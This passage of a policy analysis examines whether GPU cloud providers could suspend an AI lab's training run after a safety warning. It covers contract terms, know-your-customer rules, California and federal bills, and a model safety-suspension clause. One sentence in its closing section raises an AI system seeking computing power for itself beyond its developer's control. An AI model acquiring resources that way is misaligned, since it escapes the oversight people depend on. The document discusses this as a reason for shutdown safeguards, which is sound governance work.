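The comparison has limits, because rating agencies could favour a customer by being slightly generous in each of thousands of decisions, without openly ignoring a danger. A provider that received a specific warning of a catastrophe would face a single, much starker choice, and its managers might act even at great cost. The ratings evidence better predicts how a provider would handle a vague warning, where leniency could mean accepting the lab's first reassuring answer or never asking.

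## What could make a refusal more likely

Auditors in China stopped favouring their most important clients after the law made leniency riskier, and pollution auditors in Gujarat became more honest once plants no longer chose or paid them. New laws, contracts or loan terms might also change how neoclouds behave. Most of the available remedies would remove only some of the four obstacles to a refusal, as the table shows.

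| Remedy | Cost to the provider | Right to suspend | Knowledge of a danger | Lab moving the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government order | Mostly remains | Removed | Removed | Removed if every supplier gets the order |
| Know-your-customer rules | Remains | Partly removed | Partly removed | Partly removed |
| Required ability to shut down | Remains | Remains | Mostly remains | Remains |
| Safety-suspension clause | Removed if fees continue | Removed | Removed if an evaluator has access | Removed only if the lab keeps its promise |
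| More customers | Partly removed | Remains | Remains | Remains |

### Who could order a suspension today

The May 2025 agreement lets CoreWeave suspend OpenAI's service when a court, a law enforcement agency or one of CoreWeave's regulators requires it. But no US agency appears to have a clear power to stop an American lab's training run because the model might be dangerous. The agencies that oversee CoreWeave have powers meant for other purposes:

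- The Securities and Exchange Commission polices what CoreWeave tells investors, not what its customers compute.
- The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, enforces export controls. It warned in May 2025 that cloud providers may need a licence to train models for Chinese companies if they know the models will support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. An American lab training a model in an American data centre would normally fall outside these rules.
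- The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair business practices. To stop one quickly, it usually has to persuade a court that consumers are likely to suffer substantial harm.

The president might try the Defense Production Act of 1950, whose main powers lapse unless Congress renews them. The act lets the government put its orders ahead of those from a supplier's other customers, so officials could in theory claim the chips a lab was using. It also protects companies from damages for complying, which would stop OpenAI from suing CoreWeave. But Congress wrote the act to secure supplies for national defence, and a lab would argue that halting its research is a different purpose.

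A prosecutor or a state attorney general could instead ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, which can take effect within a day or two. They would have to show that the lab was breaking the law or about to. They would also need the order to name CoreWeave, because an order against OpenAI alone might not give CoreWeave a right to suspend service.

Even a valid order to suspend service would leave CoreWeave with most of the cost, because OpenAI's fees stop unless OpenAI's own breach was the sole cause of the suspension. The wording of a new rule could therefore determine who pays. If the rule made certain training runs illegal, a lab that started one would break its promise to obey the law, and CoreWeave could argue that the fees should continue. OpenAI might reply that section 9(c) limits CoreWeave to an indemnity for unlawful use. If the rule only let an official halt a lawful run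 in an emergency, CoreWeave would clearly lose the fees, about $11.9 million a day at its largest customer's rate.

### Know-your-customer rules

A government that wanted to issue such orders would need to know who was training the largest models. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose that the US government borrow a method from banking. Banks must verify who their customers are, find out who really owns them and report suspicious activity. Under their proposal, companies that rent out large amounts of computing power would have to do much the same.

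The checks would apply once a customer's total computation crossed a threshold, initially set at the amount used to train leading 2023 models such as GPT-4. Providers would watch for customers reaching 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached it without having passed the checks would lose access.

Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A lab using 60,000 H100-class chips at 34% utilisation would reach that total in about 11 days, and the provider would get its first warning on the sixth day, early in a 90-day run. But CoreWeave would learn little about OpenAI or Anthropic from these warnings, because it already knows who they are and any of their large runs would pass the threshold.

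The enforcement powers matter more for a refusal. Egan and Heim want the government to be able to order a provider to pause or stop supplying any customer that violates the scheme. CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI would let it obey such an order, because the scheme would give an agency authority over CoreWeave. However, the government could use this power only against a customer that broke the rules, and a lab could follow every rule and still train a dangerous model. Egan and Heim suggest that the government could later make safe development practices a condition of access, which would let it act against labs with unsafe practices.

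Enforcement could also be a problem, as it was in banking. American banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Customers then tried harder to evade the rules by splitting large cash transactions into amounts below the $10,000 reporting limit.

A lab could split a project among several neoclouds. Egan and Heim want providers to share information so they can spot this. Sharing would also make it harder for a lab to move a suspended run to another provider unnoticed. Competition law may restrict such sharing, so Egan and Heim ask the government to publish guidance on what the law allows.

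### The 2024 cloud proposal

The Commerce Department proposed a much narrower rule in January 2024. It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report foreigners who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. It would also have let the department restrict or ban foreign accounts linked to such attacks.

The proposal was based on two executive orders. President Trump's order of January 2021 dealt with foreign hackers who used American cloud services, and Egan and Heim had suggested building on it. The reports on AI training came from Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. When Trump rescinded that order, he removed the basis for the reports but left his 2021 order in place.

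The department does not appear to have issued a final rule, so the proposal places no duties on neoclouds. A final rule would have done little to make a refusal more likely, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are American companies.

### California's shutdown requirement

California came closer to placing a duty on neoclouds that serve American labs with *SB 1047*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. When a customer rented enough computing power to train such a model, the cluster's operator would have had to ask for the customer's identity and business purpose and assess whether the customer intended to train one. The operator would have had to repeat the assessment before each use of that much computing power and keep records for seven years.

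The bill would also have required the operator to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" of the machines a customer used to train or run models. CoreWeave can already cut off a customer's machines, so the requirement would have added little beyond written procedures. The bill did not tell operators when to use the capability or give them a right to use it. Even if the bill had become law, OpenAI's agreement would have barred CoreWeave from suspending a run on its own judgement.

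The fines were also small. An operator would have paid at most $50,000 for a first violation, about what CoreWeave's largest customer pays it every six minutes, and at most $10 million for a series of related violations. The state attorney general could also have sought a court injunction, which would have been a more serious threat.

Written procedures would still have had some value, because a provider that has practised a shutdown can act faster and is less likely to cut off the wrong machines. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* makes a similar point about newer proposals in California and Congress, which would allow emergency shutdowns without establishing what evidence should trigger one or whether anyone has tested the procedure. The California Legislature's next attempt, *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), did become law, but it dropped the duty on cluster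 operators and regulates large AI developers instead.

### Federal proposals of 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills before Congress that would each create an AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model.

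Hashim and colleagues describe duties for AI developers under these bills but none for compute providers. A halting order would therefore go to the lab, and if the lab ignored it, the government might need a court order before CoreWeave could cut off the machines. Congress could close this gap by adding a sentence that lets the secretary send the same order to the lab's suppliers. CoreWeave could then probably suspend OpenAI under their existing agreement, because the Commerce Department already oversees its exports.

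The SAFE AI Act would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's AI testing body, limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models". This might involve neoclouds, because computing power is one of the easiest inputs to measure and their bills could help the center check whether a lab had kept to its limit. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, but the emergency orders would be available almost immediately.

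None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so California could still revive its duties on computing clusters.

Other proposals also focus on the companies that make models. A bipartisan bill from July 2026 would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would let a judge block a model's release or use only if it posed an imminent threat of serious harm. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) puts the threshold at the death or severe injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

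Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this draft could make it legally harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. The draft's test would be especially hard to apply to a training run, because a model still in training rarely poses an imminent threat to anyone outside the lab.

The White House accord of September 2026 does not commit specialised GPU clouds to refusing AI labs. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it, but CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda and Crusoe did not. SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic, but the commitments concern how a company controls its own AI, not its customers'.

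The accord could still help a neocloud indirectly. The White House has told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, and an auditor inside a lab might learn of a danger that no supplier could see. The auditor would need permission to warn the supplier, and the supplier would need a right to act on the warning, both of which a contract could provide.

### A safety-suspension clause

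The table sketches a clause that a lab and a neocloud could add to an order form. The time limits are illustrative.

| Term | What the clause would provide |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A named outside evaluator gives written notice that the run has failed a test agreed in advance, and the lab has not paused it within 24 hours |
| Duty | The provider must then suspend the run |
| Scope | Only the machines listed as the training cluster, with the lab keeping access to its stored data |
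| Time limit | 7 days, which the evaluator may extend to 30 |
| Review | An arbitrator hears any objection within 72 hours and can end the suspension |
| Fees | The lab keeps paying, minus the electricity saved |
| Liability | The provider owes no damages for following a valid notice |
| Other machines | The lab may not continue the run elsewhere during the suspension |
| Amendment | Nobody can remove or weaken the clause without the evaluator's consent |

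The clause imposes a duty to suspend because a provider with only a right to suspend could still be too afraid of losing the customer to use it. The duty would also give the provider an excuse for refusing, as professional standards do for auditors. Because an outside evaluator judges the model, the provider doesn't have to do so or look at the lab's data.

The test has to detect danger earlier than a threshold like the one in Anthropic's draft bill would. For example, the lab and the evaluator could agree that a run must pause if the unfinished model breaks into a specified test network without help. Whoever chose the test would need to update it as models improved.

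The lab would bear nearly all the cost. In the earlier example, the lab supplies 30% of CoreWeave's revenue and expects an extra $10 billion a year from its new model. A 7-day pause would cost that lab about $186 million instead of $108 million, because it would keep paying its fees. CoreWeave would refund only what it saved on electricity, so that it would neither lose nor make money from the suspension. With a 5% chance of such a pause each year, the lab's expected cost would be about $9 million a year, or 0.2% of what it pays CoreWeave.

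Lenders would also have to agree that a suspension under the clause was not an event of default, and that fees billed during the suspension counted towards the tests in their loans. They should accept this fairly easily because the fees would continue. The monthly test in DDTL 3.0, the loan behind one of OpenAI's orders, already counts amounts that CoreWeave has billed.

The lab might still refuse to pay once its machines stopped, but it could reassure lenders by placing 30 days' fees in an account that neither side controlled. For the 30% customer, that would be about $358 million. The cash reserves behind DDTL 4.0 and probably DDTL 3.0 would also last longer than 30 days.

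The clause would be easier to put in a new order, before anyone lends against it, than to add to a contract that already backs a loan, because the lenders might have to approve the change. CoreWeave will have many chances to put it in new orders, because it plans to finance most of its growth with new contract-backed loans.

### Why a lab might agree

A lab may want outsiders to believe its promise to pause. Leading labs publish policies on what they will do if a model becomes too dangerous, but outsiders can't tell whether a lab would stop while its competitors were catching up. If the lab has given an outsider the power to stop a training run, breaking the promise becomes harder and more visible. Its managers might also want protection from investors who pressed them to continue.

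Competing labs could make the clause more attractive by signing it together. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive has called for a slowdown, with outside evaluators and an exemption from competition law so that companies can coordinate on safety. A lab with that view could offer a clause that takes effect only once named rivals have accepted the same terms. It might need the exemption first, because an agreement among competitors to limit what they produce can be illegal.

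A neocloud also has some bargaining power while chips are scarce. It could offer earlier delivery or a small discount to a lab that accepted the clause. Anthropic already tolerates some risk to its supply, since it rents from SpaceX although Musk has publicly reserved a right to take the chips back. But if only one neocloud insisted on the clause, it might lose orders to the others.

The clause would do most to remove the cost of refusing and the lack of a right to refuse, but the lab it restrains must agree to it. A lab could accept it at one neocloud and still move the run to its own data centre. That would breach the contract, and the evaluator might notice, but the neocloud could not stop it. The clause therefore suits a lab that wants to be bound, but would do little to stop one that intended to continue whatever its evaluators found. Only a government order sent to every supplier and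 enforced at the lab's own sites would be likely to stop that lab.

### Whether more customers would make a provider independent

CoreWeave's revenue has become less concentrated, which should make any one customer easier to refuse. But if the other customers are also AI labs, they may see a suspension as a threat to themselves. A simple formula includes their reaction:

share of revenue lost = refused lab's share + (share from other labs × fraction they withdraw)

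Suppose ten labs each supply 10% of a provider's revenue. If the provider refuses one and the other nine respond by moving a fifth of their business elsewhere, it loses 10% + (90% × 20%), or 28% of its revenue. CoreWeave would lose slightly more than that today by cutting off its largest customer if no other customer reacted. If only three of the provider's ten customers were labs and the other seven did not react, it would lose 14%.

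The type of customer matters as well as the number. Trading firms such as Jane Street probably have little reason to fear a suspension meant for dangerous frontier models, so a provider would gain more freedom to refuse a lab by replacing some labs with such customers than by adding another lab.

The other labs would also take time to react, because take-or-pay contracts commit them for years. At first they could withhold only new orders and advance payments. Some might approve of the suspension, especially if they had accepted the same rules or wanted the extra capacity.

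Project loans reduce the benefit of having more customers. CoreWeave as a whole may have dozens, but a subsidiary that depends on one contract loses all its income if that customer stops paying. A loan with an 85% test like DDTL 3.0's would have to combine at least seven equal contracts for the provider to lose one customer's payments for a full quarter and still pass. With six, the loss would be nearly 17%, more than the 15% the test allows. CoreWeave has begun to combine contracts, but its newest loans rely on only two or three customers.

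While CoreWeave is adding customers, labs are adding suppliers, which makes each supplier easier to replace. If both trends continue, refusing a lab may cost a neocloud less revenue but also be less likely to stop the lab's training run. Shared rules for all suppliers could solve this, but neoclouds that agreed among themselves to refuse a customer could break competition law unless the government required or permitted the agreement.

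### The case against giving neoclouds this power

Neocloud staff know how to run data centres, but few can judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. An outside evaluator would reduce that problem but could also be wrong. In the example above, a 7-day pause costs the lab about $186 million. The pause would be worth that if it had a 19% chance of preventing $1 billion in damage, or a 0.2% chance of preventing $100 billion. A society worried about very large disasters could therefore accept many false alarms, but the same pause would be hard to justify for a smaller risk.

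If an evaluator or a government makes the judgement, it could tell the lab to stop, so involving the neocloud is useful mainly when the lab will not or cannot obey. Egan and Heim mention that an AI system might try to obtain computing power for itself. A company that controlled the machines could cut the system off even if its developer had lost control of it.

Shutting down a lab's whole account to stop one experiment could also harm customers who use the lab's models, such as hospitals and banks. Listing the training machines separately would protect these customers, but would limit the lab's freedom to switch chips between training and serving users as demand changed.

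Suspension powers could also drive customers away from the companies that have them. A lab that feared an interruption might build more of its own data centres. Egan and Heim warn that if the United States acted alone, some customers might move to countries with weaker rules. Governments could reduce this problem by applying the same rules to labs' own large data centres, a possibility Egan and Heim leave open.

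Smaller developers might suffer more than the largest labs. Under money-laundering rules, some banks have closed the accounts of lawful charities and money-transfer firms because checking these customers cost more than the banks earned from them. A neocloud might similarly drop a university or start-up whose work looked unusual, while trying hard to keep OpenAI. A high threshold would exempt most small developers, and a right of appeal would help the rest.

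A provider could also abuse the power to suspend a lab. SpaceX, Microsoft and Google all compete with some of the labs they supply. Such a company might use a safety warning to delay a rival, or to escape an old contract when prices rose. The model clause guards against this by having an outside evaluator decide when to suspend and by keeping the chips reserved for the suspended lab. The lab should also be able to veto the evaluator, or the provider could pick one that favours it.

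Governments could also abuse cloud providers' power to refuse customers, particularly through informal pressure of the kind that may have led Amazon to remove WikiLeaks. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a New York financial regulator would have violated the First Amendment if she had pressured insurers and banks to drop the National Rifle Association because of its political views, as the group alleged. The ruling might help a lab that officials targeted for its opinions, but the courts have not settled whether training a model counts as speech.

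Requiring written orders, with reasons that a court could examine, would protect labs better. But full hearings take time, and a training run might finish before one ended. In an emergency, a US federal judge can already issue a temporary restraining order before hearing from the other side, then hear both sides soon afterwards. The order generally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it.
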